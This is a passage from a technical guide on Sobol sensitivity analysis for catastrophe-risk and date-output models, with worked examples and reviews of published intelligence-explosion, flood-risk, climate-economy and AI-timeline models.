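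The gap between T and S also doesn't show the direction of an interaction, because variance is calculated from squared deviations. Suppose two conditions each have a probability of 0.5. If both are needed for a catastrophe, each input has an S of 1/3 and a T of 2/3. If either is enough, the indices are the same. But the two conditions together raise the risk by more than the sum of their individual effects in the first model, and by less in the second.

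To see the direction of an interaction, the analyst can calculate the pair term f_ij from the decomposition. When both conditions hold, this term is +0.25 if both are needed and −0.25 if either is enough. A plot can also help, such as the individual conditional expectation curves in the engineering example, each of which shows how the output changes with one input while the others stay fixed. For the two interacting inputs, the average curve is almost flat, but the individual curves show clearly different trends. Regression coefficients also have a sign, as Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021) note in *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*, but a single input's coefficient gives only the direction of its overall linear effect.

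Second-order indices identify interacting pairs, but there are 45 of them for ten inputs and 253 for 23. *Conditional Mean Independence, Global Sensitivity Analysis, and Variable Screening* (2026) extends a method based on nearest neighbours (runs with similar input values) to these indices. Pairs may still explain little of the variance. When three conditions each have a probability of 0.1, each pair has an index of 0.08, and the three pairs together account for 24% of the variance, compared with 73% for the three-way interaction.

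Group indices need fewer calculations and can show which part of a model contains the interactions. In the cascade example, the trigger and link together have a closed index of 0.497 and a total-order index of 0.503, so nearly all of their interaction is with each other rather than with the direct route. In a model of many threats, the analyst can group the inputs by threat to find out whether the interactions are mostly within threats or between them.

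An analyst reading a published index for a pair of inputs should check whether it is the closed or the second-order index. *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?* (2020) uses the closed index. In the horizon model, the closed index for D and g is 1, but their second-order index is 0.058.

Shapley effects, which Owen proposed in 2014 using an idea from game theory, give each input a single number that includes its interactions. An input's Shapley effect is the share of variance removed by learning that input, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be learned. With only two inputs, this is the average of S_i and T_i, or 0.275 for D and 0.725 for g in the horizon model. Il Idrissi and colleagues note that the effects are never negative and always sum to 1. When the inputs are independent, each interaction is split equally among the inputs involved, so the effects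 also don't show which inputs interact or in which direction.

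## What changes when the output is a date?

A date is an intuitive output for a catastrophe model, but it is difficult to analyze with Sobol indices. Slow growth can push the date thousands of years away, and some runs never reach the threshold. The headline year may also be a percentile of many runs, whereas the indices describe the variance across those runs. These difficulties can arise in Apocalypse Clock, the web model of 23 threats mentioned earlier.

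### A clock for 23 threats

Apocalypse Clock groups threats into three domains (civilisation, the biosphere and technology) and scores each threat on six criteria: scale, urgency, acceleration, interdependence, irreversibility and governance failure. A weighted combination of the six gives a base score. Dependency amplification then adjusts that score for the influence of other threats, using a network of declared links. The user can change the strength of this amplification, but according to the site, high values can saturate the adjusted scores. Once a score reaches its ceiling, raising an input further has no effect on it.

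Horizon functions then turn scores and growth rates into dates at which threats cross their thresholds. The default threshold is a score of 8.5, and individual thresholds must lie between 7.8 and 9.2. These inputs resemble D and g in the two-input horizon model, although the site does not give the formulas. A Monte Carlo simulation repeats the calculation with different input values. Four rules combine the threats: one lets low scores offset high ones, one uses only the worst threat, one weights threats by their links, and one simulates a cascade that starts when enough threats are active.

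The headline year on the site is the 90th percentile of the cascade horizon, the year by which 90% of the cascade runs have crossed, so it marks the late end of the range. In the two-input horizon model, half of all runs cross within 33.3 years, while the 90th percentile is 73.4 years. The site also shows probabilities of crossing by 2035 and 2050, but it calculates these with a different rule, which lets scores offset one another. The site calls its results a "structured heuristic under deep uncertainty" and warns that they are not a validated forecast.

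An optional panel shows Sobol indices computed with Jansen's formulas, alongside a one-at-a-time analysis and other diagnostics, none of which changes the headline year. The site does not document which inputs the panel varies, how it samples them, its base sample size or which output it analyses, and there appears to be no public code repository or methods paper that does. The output could be the cascade date, the date from another rule, or the site's Global Stress Index, which scores present conditions from 0 to 100, and each would have its own Sobol indices.

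The number of runs also depends on the number of inputs. Six scores for each of 23 threats make 138 inputs, so a base sample of N = 1,024 would need 1,024 × 140 = 143,360 runs. Treating each threat's six scores as a group, and swapping all six columns at once, reduces this to 1,024 × 25 = 25,600 runs and shows which threats drive the output. Grouping by criterion instead takes 1,024 × 8 = 8,192 runs and shows which kinds of judgement drive it.

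### When growth can be close to zero

The variance of the horizon H is finite only because g has a positive lower bound. If g is uniform from a to b, the mean square of 1/g is 1/(ab), which grows without limit as a approaches zero. With b = 0.10, lowering a from 0.02 to 0.001 raises the standard deviation of H from 23 to 186 years and cuts S_D from 0.25 to 0.02. If a is zero, the variance is infinite, and every Sobol index is a ratio of infinite or undefined quantities, so it has no defined value.

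Most runs look ordinary, and the median horizon is 40 years. For any t above 30, the probability that H exceeds t years is 20/t, so only 2% of runs have a horizon beyond 1,000 years. But this probability falls so slowly that even the mean of H is infinite.

A model of AI progress has the same problem. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, study a feedback loop in which better software speeds up the research that improves it. In the simplest version, capability becomes infinite after a time inversely proportional to a feedback exponent, ε. They take their uncertainty about ε from a published estimate, which makes values near zero plausible. When ε is positive, the median wait is 17.3 months, but 15% of waits exceed five years and 7% exceed ten. They prove that the mean wait is infinite whenever the probability density of ε is positive at zero. (They present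 these dates as illustrations of the mathematics, not as forecasts.)

Software still prints indices in such cases, because any finite sample has a finite variance. With g uniform from 0 to 0.10, the longest run in a large sample supplies on average about 60% of the sum of the squared horizons, however many runs there are. Suppose that one run is so long that it dominates completely, and that its row has D = 1.5 in matrix A and D = 2.4 in matrix B. Jansen's formulas then depend on which matrix contains the tiny growth rate:

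| Location of the tiny g | S_D | T_D | S_g | T_g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix A | −1.56 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Matrix B | 0 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.39 |

For example, if the tiny g is in A, the runs from A and A_B(D) give 1.5/g and 2.4/g. All the other runs are negligible, so T_D is (1.5 − 2.4)²/1.5² = 0.36. This estimate depends only on two values of D in one row. Doubling the sample doesn't help, because a larger sample usually contains an even smaller growth rate, which then dominates the estimate. An analyst can look for this problem by checking what share of the variance comes from the longest few runs and whether the input distributions allow a denominator of zero.

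### Runs that never reach the threshold

If growth can be zero or negative, some runs have no date. In the model of Li and colleagues, this happens in about a quarter of the draws of ε. The analyst must assign these runs a value or exclude them, and this choice can change the indices more than any refinement of the sample.

Let g in the horizon model be uniform from −0.02 to 0.10, so that one run in six never crosses. A common solution is to cap the horizon, recording every run that has not crossed by year 100 as 100. This also makes the variance finite. The exact indices for three caps, and for dropping the late runs instead, are:

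| Treatment | Runs capped or dropped | S_D | S_g | T_D | T_g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap at 50 years | 50% | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.87 |
| Cap at 100 years | 33% | 0.06 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| Cap at 1,000 years | 18% | 0.003 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Drop runs beyond 100 years | 33% | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.87 |

Raising the cap from 50 to 1,000 years cuts the first-order index of D by a factor of about 50. With the high cap, most of the variance comes from the gap between runs recorded as 1,000 and runs that cross within a few decades, and growth almost entirely determines which group a run belongs to. An analyst relying on the 1,000-year results might fix D at a single value, although D accounts for up to a quarter of the variance over the next 50 years.

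Dropping the runs that don't cross within 100 years makes D and g dependent, because a run with a distant threshold crosses in time only if growth is fast. The indices rely on D and g being independent. Jansen's formulas also need complete pairs of runs, so dropping one run makes its partner unusable. If the analyst drops only the runs with zero or negative growth, the remaining growth rates are uniform from 0 to 0.10, and the output's variance is infinite again.

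A cap that matches the period of interest is easier to defend than one, such as 9,999, chosen to keep a program from crashing. For someone planning a century ahead, "years until crossing, up to 100" is a meaningful output. Anyone reporting indices for a capped date should give the cap and the share of runs that reach it.

### The date, its logarithm, or a deadline

Analysing the logarithm of the date, or whether a run crosses by a deadline, can avoid some of these choices. This table shows which outputs have well-defined indices for the two wider ranges of g, without any cap:

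| Output | g from 0 to 0.10 | g from −0.02 to 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Date H | Undefined: infinite variance | Undefined: some runs have no date |
| ln H | S_D = 0.09, S_g = 0.91 | Undefined: some runs have no date |
| Crossed within 30 years? | S_D = 0.17, S_g = 0.50 | S_D = 0.13, S_g = 0.54 |
| Crossed within 100 years? | S_D = 0.02, S_g = 0.79 | S_D = 0.01, S_g = 0.88 |

The logarithm works when growth is always positive, however slow. Only the deadline works in every case, because a run that never crosses counts as a "no", but it treats a crossing in year 31 the same as no crossing. The interactions that a deadline creates also remain, and account for a third of the variance at 30 years in both columns.

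For a model like Apocalypse Clock, the safest output to analyse first would be whether a run crosses the threshold by a fixed deadline, such as 2050. If a large share of runs never cross, the analyst can report that share, and the Sobol indices for whether a run ever crosses, separately from any analysis of dates.

### Explaining a 90th percentile

Even when the variance is finite, Sobol indices do not explain a headline figure such as the 90th percentile (the 0.9 quantile, or the value that 90% of runs fall below). They measure fluctuations around the mean, and *Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026), a paper on rank-based estimators, describes them as less appropriate for studying a median, a quantile or a tail.

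Quantile-oriented indices replace the squared error behind the variance with a different penalty. Suppose someone has to name a single year θ before seeing the true horizon. Each year by which the horizon exceeds θ costs 0.9, and each year by which it falls short costs 0.1. The choice of θ with the lowest average cost is the 90th percentile. For a general quantile level α, the cost is

ψ_α(Y, θ) = α(Y − θ) if Y is above θ, and (1 − α)(θ − Y) otherwise.

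The index of input i is the proportion by which the lowest average cost falls once the forecaster knows X_i:

S_i^α = 1 − E[min over θ of E[ψ_α(Y, θ) | X_i]] / min over θ of E[ψ_α(Y, θ)].

With squared error in place of ψ_α, this formula gives the ordinary first-order index. Maume-Deschamps and Niang (2017), in *Estimation of Quantile Oriented Sensitivity Indices*, show that the lowest cost equals 1 − α times the gap between the average of the runs above the quantile and the average of all runs. In the original horizon model, the runs above the 90th percentile average 94.1 years, which is 53.9 years above the overall mean. The lowest cost is therefore a tenth of 53.9, or 5.4. Knowing D reduces it to 4.4, and knowing g reduces it to 1.8. The results at three quantiles are:

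| Quantile of H | Index of D | Index of g |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile (17.5 years) | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Median (33.3 years) | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| 90th percentile (73.4 years) | 0.19 | 0.66 |

The two inputs are almost equally important for early dates, but g is more than three times as important for late ones. The ordinary indices, 0.25 and 0.70, resemble the last row because long horizons dominate the variance. An analyst who used them to study an early catastrophe would overestimate the importance of g relative to the other input.

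The ranking can also reverse. Maume-Deschamps and Niang analyse one exponentially distributed input minus another. The two have equal variances, so each has a Sobol index of 0.5. Their quantile-oriented indices are 0.09 and 0.70 at the 5th percentile, but 0.80 and 0.06 at the 99th. In *New sensitivity analysis subordinated to a contrast* (2013), one input of a standard test function has a first-order Sobol index of zero but a large index at extreme quantiles, where it outranks an input with a nonzero Sobol index.

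These indices need a different estimation method from Jansen's. Maume-Deschamps and Niang use two independent samples and estimate each conditional quantile by smoothing over runs with similar input values. With 100,000 runs, an index of 0.06 at the 99th percentile still had a 95% interval of 0.03 to 0.09. *Quantile based global sensitivity measures* (2016) proposes two other measures for ranking the inputs that contribute to extreme outputs.

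Another approach asks how far the percentile would move if an input changed slightly. Tsanakas and Millossovich (2016), in *Sensitivity analysis using risk measures*, take the derivative of a risk measure, such as a percentile or the average of the runs beyond it, with respect to a small random shock to one input. For a percentile q and a proportional shock, the sensitivity is

E[X_i · ∂f/∂X_i | Y = q],

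which averages the local effect of the input over the runs at that percentile. In the horizon model, D · ∂H/∂D = H and g · ∂H/∂g = −H, so the sensitivities of the 90th percentile are 73.4 and −73.4 years. A 1% increase in every value of D delays it by 0.73 years, and a 1% increase in every growth rate brings it forward by about the same amount. This result doesn't contradict the ranking of g above D, because the indices measure the effect of learning an input rather than changing it. A shock that stretches an input's spread around its mean, instead of moving all its values in one direction, separates the two clearly. A 1% stretch delays the 90th percentile by 0.08 years for D and 0.7 years for g.

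A cascade trigger complicates these derivatives because the output jumps when the model crosses the trigger. Pesenti, Millossovich and Tsanakas (2023), in *Differential Quantile-Based Sensitivity in Discontinuous Models*, derive formulas for inputs that act through such jumps and prove that the derivatives exist under weak technical conditions.

The analyst can also calculate ordinary Sobol indices for the percentile by treating a whole simulation as one model evaluation. This suits settings that stay fixed within each simulation, such as the strength of dependency amplification. With five settings and N = 1,024, the analysis would take 7,168 simulations, or about seven million runs if each simulation has 1,000 runs.

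*Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures* (2018) questions the use of quantiles here, arguing that the sensitivity of a quantile is harder to interpret than the sensitivity of whether an event occurs. The horizon model gives some support to this view. An index for crossing by 2050 can be explained by stating the year, but it takes a paragraph to explain "Learning g cuts the expected loss of a 90th-percentile forecast by 66%".

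### Randomness inside the model

Some models give different dates for identical inputs because they simulate chance events, such as an infection or a research breakthrough. In the model of Li and colleagues, improvements arrive at random times. When every parameter is fixed and each improvement doubles capability, the wait averages 19.0 months, and 90% of waits fall between 9.7 and 31.9 months. The infinite mean described earlier comes entirely from uncertainty about ε, not from this randomness.

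The analyst can average out the randomness, hold it fixed or treat it as another input. Hridoy and colleagues average it out, so their indices explain the expected outcome, not that of a single history. Kouye, Mazo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exploiting deterministic algorithms to perform global sensitivity analysis of continuous-time Markov chain* that analysts who study the mean and variance of the simulations separately may find that a parameter matters for one but not the other.

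To see the difference in the horizon model, multiply H by a random factor W with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging over W gives back the original indices. Treating W as an input gives:

| | S, with W averaged out | S, with W as an input | T, with W as an input |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| g | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| W | – | 0.37 | 0.50 |

The total-order index of W is 0.50, so research on D and g could reduce the variance of the date by at most half on average. This limit is not visible when W is averaged out.

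Holding the randomness fixed means using the same random numbers in every run, usually by fixing the program's seed. The model then gives the same output whenever its inputs are the same, but another seed may give different indices. Kouye and colleagues describe a method by Hart and colleagues that therefore treats the indices as random quantities. Apocalypse Clock lets users reuse a seed, which reproduces a result exactly but does not show how much the result would change with a different seed.

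A less obvious problem with treating randomness as an input is that total-order indices can depend on how a program generates its random outcomes, even when their distribution is the same. Let X be −1 or 1 with equal probability, and let Z be a random number with a distribution symmetric around zero. One program returns Z, and another returns X times Z. For either value of X, both programs produce the same distribution of outputs, but X has a total-order index of 0 in the first and 1 in the second.

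Kouye and colleagues prove that the first-order indices of the uncertain parameters and the total-order index of the randomness avoid this ambiguity, because they are the same for every correct program. The total-order indices of the parameters and the first-order index of the randomness may differ between programs. The researchers also compare three simulation methods for a model of the spread of SARS-CoV-2, and note that the most common one does not allow separate control of the randomness in each type of transition, such as infection or recovery. Before fixing a parameter because its total-order index is small, an analyst should check that the result does not depend on how the program uses its random numbers.

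### Indices that change over time

A model that produces a date usually simulates a path towards it, and an analyst can calculate indices at every point along that path. In the horizon model, the logarithm of the danger level relative to its threshold after t years is gt − D, which is zero at the moment of crossing. Its variance is t² · Var(g) + Var(D), so

S_g(t) = t² · Var(g) / [t² · Var(g) + Var(D)].

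Today, all the uncertainty comes from D. In year 25 the growth rate matters as much as D, and by year 50 it accounts for 80% of the variance. A single index for the date does not show this change.

Comparing indices between years can mislead, because each year's index is a share of a different variance. In *Variance-based sensitivity analysis for time-dependent processes*, Alexanderian, Gremaud and Smith (2017) call this the yardstick problem and illustrate it with an oscillator whose swings die away. The damping rate's index rises over time while the total variance shrinks towards zero, and they consider the apparent growth in influence largely an artefact of the method.

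Their solution is to add up the variances over time before dividing:

S_i over the period = (sum of V_i(t) over all times) / (sum of Var(Y(t)) over all times).

Summing the variances over time gives little weight to times with little variance. Over the first 50 years of the horizon model, g has an index of 0.57, compared with 0.80 in year 50 alone. *Sensitivity analysis for multidimensional and functional outputs* (Gamboa, Janon and colleagues, 2013) generalizes the index to outputs that are vectors or whole curves, and shows that the usual pick-freeze design can estimate it. With Jansen's formulas, the analyst adds the squared differences over all the time points and divides by twice the summed variances, which requires no extra runs.

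Indices for whether a run has crossed by year t also change over time. In the original horizon model, they are undefined before year 10, when no run has crossed, and after year 150, when every run has. In between, the share due to interactions falls from 93% at 10.6 years to 33% at 30 years, then rises to 63% at 100 years. Interactions are strongest when crossing is very rare or nearly certain, because only a particular combination of D and g then produces the exceptional runs.

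### Near a tipping point

At a tipping point, a small change in an input moves the system towards a different long-term state. *The Role of Bifurcations in Parameter Estimation* (Beer, Kuehn and Piazzola, 2026) studies a simple model of vegetation in dry regions, with uncertain rainfall, plant mortality, initial water and initial plant cover. If rainfall is less than twice the mortality rate (in the model's units), all the plants eventually die. Above that level, the starting conditions determine whether the region becomes desert or keeps its vegetation.

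Beer and colleagues drew 5,000 input samples in each of four regions around the tipping point and calculated indices at 1,000 times. In one region where every run ends in desert, interactions between inputs strongly affect plant cover during the decline. Once plant cover reaches zero in every run, it has no variance and its indices are undefined, but Beer and colleagues report them as zero. A reader who saw only these final values might conclude that none of the inputs matters, even though the inputs affect how the collapse unfolds.

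In the region where vegetation survives, rainfall has much more influence than mortality. The starting conditions have negligible first-order indices, but their interactions still affect the amount of water. The results are hardest to interpret in the region that contains the tipping point, where some runs end in desert and others in vegetation. The long-term variance there depends partly on the distance between the two states and on how many runs end in each. An analyst can separate these effects by first calculating indices for the final state, then studying the timing within each group of runs. But selecting runs by their outcome makes the inputs dependent, as dropping late runs did in the horizon model, so the second step needs methods that allow for dependent inputs.

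## What have these analyses found in published models?

Researchers have calculated Sobol indices for a model of runaway AI progress, for flood risk, and for models that combine climate and economy. In the AI model, uncertainty about how quickly AI becomes more efficient accounts for 45% of the variance on its own and about 76% when its interactions with other inputs are included. Studies of several other models of AI risk and AI progress use importance measures that do not divide the variance among the inputs.

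### A software-driven intelligence explosion

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models a feedback loop in which AI systems help develop better AI systems. A software-driven intelligence explosion happens if this loop makes AI progress keep accelerating, even when the amount of computing hardware and the number of human researchers are fixed. Such an explosion could lead to a catastrophe, but the model does not include that step.

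The loop can sustain itself only if AI improves in both efficiency and capability. Efficiency is the research output from each unit of computing power on tasks that AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks that it can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans slow the whole loop. Improving capability alone spreads the same computing power across more and more tasks.

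Let A be the level of AI technology and R the research output. The growth rate of A is

growth rate = δ · R^λ / A^β,

where δ is a constant, β reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ is at most 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. As A rises, efficiency grows as A^η and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks as A^(−μ). Research output eventually grows as A^η or as A^(μ/(1−σ)), whichever is slower. Here σ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how easily more output on one task can make up for less on another. For the growth rate to keep rising, R^λ has to outpace A^β in both cases, which gives two conditions:

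r_E = λη/β > 1 (efficiency)

r_C = λμ/[(1 − σ)β] > 1 (capability)

A has no natural units, so nobody can measure η, μ or β directly. But if A grew at a constant rate over some past period, then β times the growth rate of A must have equalled λ times the growth rate of research input, g_R. Efficiency grows η times as fast as A, so its growth rate, g_ν, gives

r_E = g_ν/g_R.

For capability, Tadepalli uses the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes half the time. If long tasks become rarer according to a power law with index k, the human-only share of the work shrinks at k times the growth rate of the time horizon, g_h. Only a share s of that growth comes from better software instead of more computing power, so

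r_C = k · s · g_h / [(1 − σ) · g_R].

The model therefore has six inputs, which Tadepalli treats as independent because the estimates come from unrelated data. Each run outputs 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The table gives yearly growth rates on a logarithmic scale.

| Input | Baseline | Range | Distribution | First-order index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency progress, g_ν | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 | log-normal | 0.45 |
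| Research input growth, g_R | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 | log-uniform | 0.11 |
| Task-length index, k | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | log-uniform | 0.02 |
| Substitution between tasks, σ | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | uniform | 0.02 |
| Software share, s | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | uniform | 0.01 |
| Time-horizon growth, g_h | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 | log-normal | 0.00 |

In 200,000 draws of the inputs, both conditions hold in 49% of draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is a share of draws from distributions chosen to span the published evidence, not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

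With a share of 49%, the output variance is 0.49 × 0.51, or about 0.25, which is the maximum for a yes-or-no output. Learning the exact value of g_ν, the most important input, would reduce the variance to about 0.14 on average. An event with a probability of 84% (or 16%) has about the same variance, so considerable doubt would usually remain.

### Why efficiency progress dominates

Tadepalli also divides the draws into fifths by their rate of efficiency progress. To the nearest percent, 0% of the slowest fifth lead to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth. In the slowest fifth, efficiency rates are below about 0.66, and research input growth is never less than 0.64, so the efficiency condition almost always fails. In the fastest fifth, efficiency rates exceed about 1.29, and research input growth is at most 1.15, so the condition always holds. An explosion then depends only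 on the capability condition, which holds in 85% of all draws.

The four inputs that affect only capability have tiny first-order indices, although some of their ranges are wide. Across the range of σ, r_C changes by a factor of almost six. The indices are tiny because the capability condition alone prevents an explosion in only 7% of draws. It usually holds, and in about half of the draws where it fails, the efficiency condition fails too. Time-horizon growth also has a narrow range, and its index rounds to zero.

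The paper reports no total-order indices, but it gives a group index for the five inputs other than efficiency progress. Learning all five would remove 24% of the variance. As the section on the two kinds of index explained, an input's total-order index is 1 minus the closed index of all the others, so

T for efficiency progress = 1 − 0.24 = 0.76.

The six first-order indices sum to 0.61, which leaves 0.39 for interactions. Interactions involving efficiency progress account for 0.76 − 0.45 = 0.31 of this, and interactions among the other five inputs account for the remaining 0.08. Tadepalli's comparison of 45% with 24% is correct, but it leaves out the 31% that comes from interactions between efficiency progress and the other inputs.

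The published shares of draws are also enough to estimate a total-order index for the four capability inputs as a group. If efficiency progress and research input growth were both known, the capability inputs could affect the result only where the efficiency condition holds, which is in 56% of draws. In those draws the capability condition holds in 49/56, or 87.5%, of cases. The average remaining variance is therefore about 0.56 × 0.875 × 0.125 = 0.061, and dividing by 0.25 gives a total-order index of about 0.24. (The true value is very slightly lower, because the 87.5% varies with research input growth.)

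So fixing all four capability inputs because each has a first-order index of 0.02 or less would cause an error of at least about a quarter of the variance. The same calculation gives the pair of efficiency progress and research input growth a closed index of about 0.76. Subtracting their first-order indices, 0.45 and 0.11, leaves about 0.2 for their interaction, which is half of the variance due to interactions in the model.

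Much of the interaction comes from the yes-or-no output. Tadepalli's distributions allow an exact calculation for the efficiency condition, which has only two inputs:

| Output | Efficiency progress | Research input growth | Other inputs | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln r_E | 0.85 | 0.15 | – | 0 |
| Is r_E above 1? | 0.63 | 0.10 | – | 0.27 |
| Do both conditions hold? | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.39 |

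As in the two-input horizon model, the inputs don't interact on the logarithmic scale, but the yes-or-no question creates an interaction, which is 0.27 here. Also requiring the capability condition raises the total to 0.39. Efficiency progress ranks first in every row, so its rank doesn't depend on which of these outputs the analyst chooses.

The distribution for efficiency progress is narrower than the spread of the estimates behind it. Tadepalli pools four estimates: 1.17 a year from the falling price of running AI models, 0.99 from the training of language models, 0.92 from computer vision, and 0.09 from a study that counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale. The first gets half the weight and the others a sixth each. The spread of the pooled distribution averages the error margins within each source and leaves out the differences between sources. Its 95% range, 0.42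 to 2.02, excludes the fourth estimate. The index of 0.45 is therefore based on less uncertainty about efficiency than the published estimates show.

### Flood risk in New Orleans

Flood modellers have records, and their sensitivity analyses can be much larger. In *Deep Uncertainty Surrounding Coastal Flood Risk Projections*, Wong and Keller (2017) studied the levees around central New Orleans. A flood there would be a local disaster, but the model has the same basic parts as a catastrophe-risk model: a slowly rising danger, a threshold and uncertain inputs.

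The sea-level part of the model has 41 uncertain parameters describing the climate, oceans, glaciers and ice sheets. Other inputs describe sinking land, storm surges and the height of the levee. Each run produces the average yearly probability, between 2015 and 2065, that water rises over the top of the levee. Wong and Keller ran the model 10,248,000 times and used 50,000 bootstrap resamples to calculate confidence intervals for the indices. They chose the sample size so that every interval would be narrower than 10% of the largest total-order index.

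The shape parameter of the storm-surge distribution has a first-order index of 0.77. Levee height has an index of 0.08, and the scale parameter of the surge distribution has an index of 0.06. No other first-order index is statistically significant.

The shape parameter controls how quickly very high surges become rare. In the standard distribution for yearly maxima, the chance that the highest surge of the year exceeds a height z is

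1 − exp(−[1 + ξ(z − m)/b]^(−1/ξ)),

where m is the location, b the scale and ξ the shape. Take a levee that stands five scale units above m. The yearly chance of a flood is 0.7% if ξ is close to zero, 3.1% if ξ is 0.2 and 6.2% if ξ is 0.4. (These values are illustrations, not estimates for New Orleans.) The shape is also hard to estimate, because it depends on the rarest events. The local tide gauge had only 36 full years of data, and Wong and Keller needed to know about surges that happen once in 100 or 500 years.

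The levee's height has a total-order index of 0.15, nearly twice its first-order index. Most of the difference comes from its interaction with the shape parameter (second-order index 0.05). This makes sense because an extra metre of levee prevents more floods under some surge distributions than under others.

The total-order indices for the climate and the ice sheets are harder to accept. Wong and Keller report 0.25 for the sensitivity of the climate to carbon dioxide and 0.37, 0.29 and 0.27 for three properties of the Antarctic ice sheet. But the three significant first-order indices sum to 0.91. If the inputs were independent, all other effects, including interactions, would account for the remaining 0.09 of the variance, and no input outside those three could have a total-order index above 0.09.

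A likely explanation is that the inputs were not independent. Wong and Keller estimated the sea-level parameters jointly, by fitting the model to past observations, which usually makes parameters depend on one another. For example, two ice-sheet parameters may each vary widely as long as a high value of one goes with a low value of the other. Swapping one column between the sample matrices then creates combinations that do not fit the observations, and the output can change far more than it would for any plausible combination. That would inflate the total-order indices of jointly fitted parameters, the kind of input with large total-order indices here. The bootstrap cannot detect this, because it resamples the same runs.

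The ranking of the surge's shape parameter in first place is more credible, because earlier studies of coastal flooding also found that storm surges dominate the uncertainty. The ice-sheet indices should not be read as shares of the variance.

The path of future emissions and the parameters for a rapid collapse of Antarctic ice have little influence on the result. Wong and Keller explain that the emissions paths barely diverge before the middle of the century, and expect both inputs to matter much more in an analysis that runs to 2100. The emissions result also depends on giving each of four emissions paths a probability of one quarter. Wong and Keller do this because Sobol indices require a distribution for every input, even though they keep 18 scenarios separate in the main part of their study to avoid assigning probabilities to them.

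### Models that combine climate and economy

Wong and Keller took their rule for the sample size from a 2014 study by Butler and co-workers, who applied global sensitivity analysis to integrated assessment models. In these models, economic activity produces emissions, which warm the planet, and the warming damages the economy. Economists use the models to calculate how much harm an extra tonne of carbon dioxide does.

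Such a loop does not always produce strong interactions. William Nordhaus's climate-economy model has a mean dimension of 1.09, which means that interactions account for at most 9% of the variance, because the mean dimension counts every interaction at least twice. The mean dimension of Tadepalli's model is at least 1.39. Its yes-or-no output probably explains part of the difference.

More elaborate versions of these models can be too slow to analyze directly. In the lecture notes *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance*, Scheidegger (2026) teaches economists to train a neural network or a Gaussian process as a substitute for the model and use it for sensitivity analysis and policy design. One application is a search for carbon taxes that leave nobody worse off, which would otherwise require solving the full model thousands of times.

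*Sensitivity Analysis of an Integrated Climate-Economic Model* (Bolker, Grasselli and Holmes, 2021) examines four economic parameters of a model that can settle into more than one long-term state, oscillate without limit or run away. To compute Sobol indices for such a model, an analyst has to decide what to record for the runaway cases, as for runs that never reach a threshold.

### Forecasts of AI progress

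The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts the dates of several milestones, beginning with the automated coder, an AI that can replace the whole programming staff of a leading AI company. Its forecasts come from Monte Carlo simulation, which provides the random runs that a variance-based analysis would need. But in most of its published comparisons, the project changes one assumption and measures how far the date moves.

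The model extrapolates METR's time horizon to the level an automated coder would need. By default, it assumes a superexponential trend, in which each doubling of the horizon tends to come more easily than the last. With one forecaster's settings, changing this to an exponential trend delays the automated coder's predicted arrival by five years, to 2034. If the horizon also doubles about every four months, as it has recently, the exponential trend gives 2030.

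These results cover three of the four combinations of trend and doubling time. The forecast date is 2029 with the default superexponential trend, 2034 with the exponential trend, and 2030 with the exponential trend and faster doubling. Without the superexponential trend with faster doubling, the results can't show whether the two assumptions interact, meaning whether faster doubling would bring the date forward by something other than four years under that trend. The doubling time is also uncertain. In 2026 the two forecasters of the AI Futures Project shortened their median estimates from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months.

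The project also compares groups of runs selected by their output. It calculates how the time for each doubling of research speed would change after full automation if only the AI's judgement about which research to pursue kept improving. Each doubling takes less than about 70% as long as the one before in 17% of all runs, and in 35% of the runs in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027. So early dates tend to go with fast progress afterwards. This comparison links two outputs, but it doesn't show how much of the variance in either comes from a particular input.

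Part of that link exists because the project deliberately correlated the parameters for how fast AI improves at coding with those for how fast it improves at research judgement. The standard Sobol design would break these correlations when it swaps columns, a problem that probably also affected the New Orleans results. An analyst could instead swap the correlated parameters together as a group, provided the group is independent of the other inputs.

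METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the original model for having 33 parameters and for being too sensitive to one of them, which determines whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier. Changing that parameter alone could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters and gives a median of 2032 for the year in which AI can do 99% of the tasks in AI research and development.

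METR measures importance by fixing one parameter at a series of values, sampling all the others, and plotting the median year at each value. This is close to the idea behind a first-order index, but it uses the median instead of the mean and does not calculate variance. The two parameters that delay the date most are β, which measures diminishing returns to software research, and the amount of technical progress needed to automate more tasks. The other parameters have modest effects. For example, the relative importance of labour and computing power in research matters little because both are growing quickly.

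In the two-input horizon model, METR's method would give a median of 20 to 100 years as g varies and 17 to 50 years as D varies. These ranges match the middle column and row of the first table because, with only one other input, the median run has that input at its median. With more inputs, METR's method has a clear advantage over changing one input at a time because it needs no baseline for the rest. But separate curves cannot show interactions. METR concludes that the date would slip past 2036 only if both important parameters were high, and checking this directly would require plotting the median against the two together.

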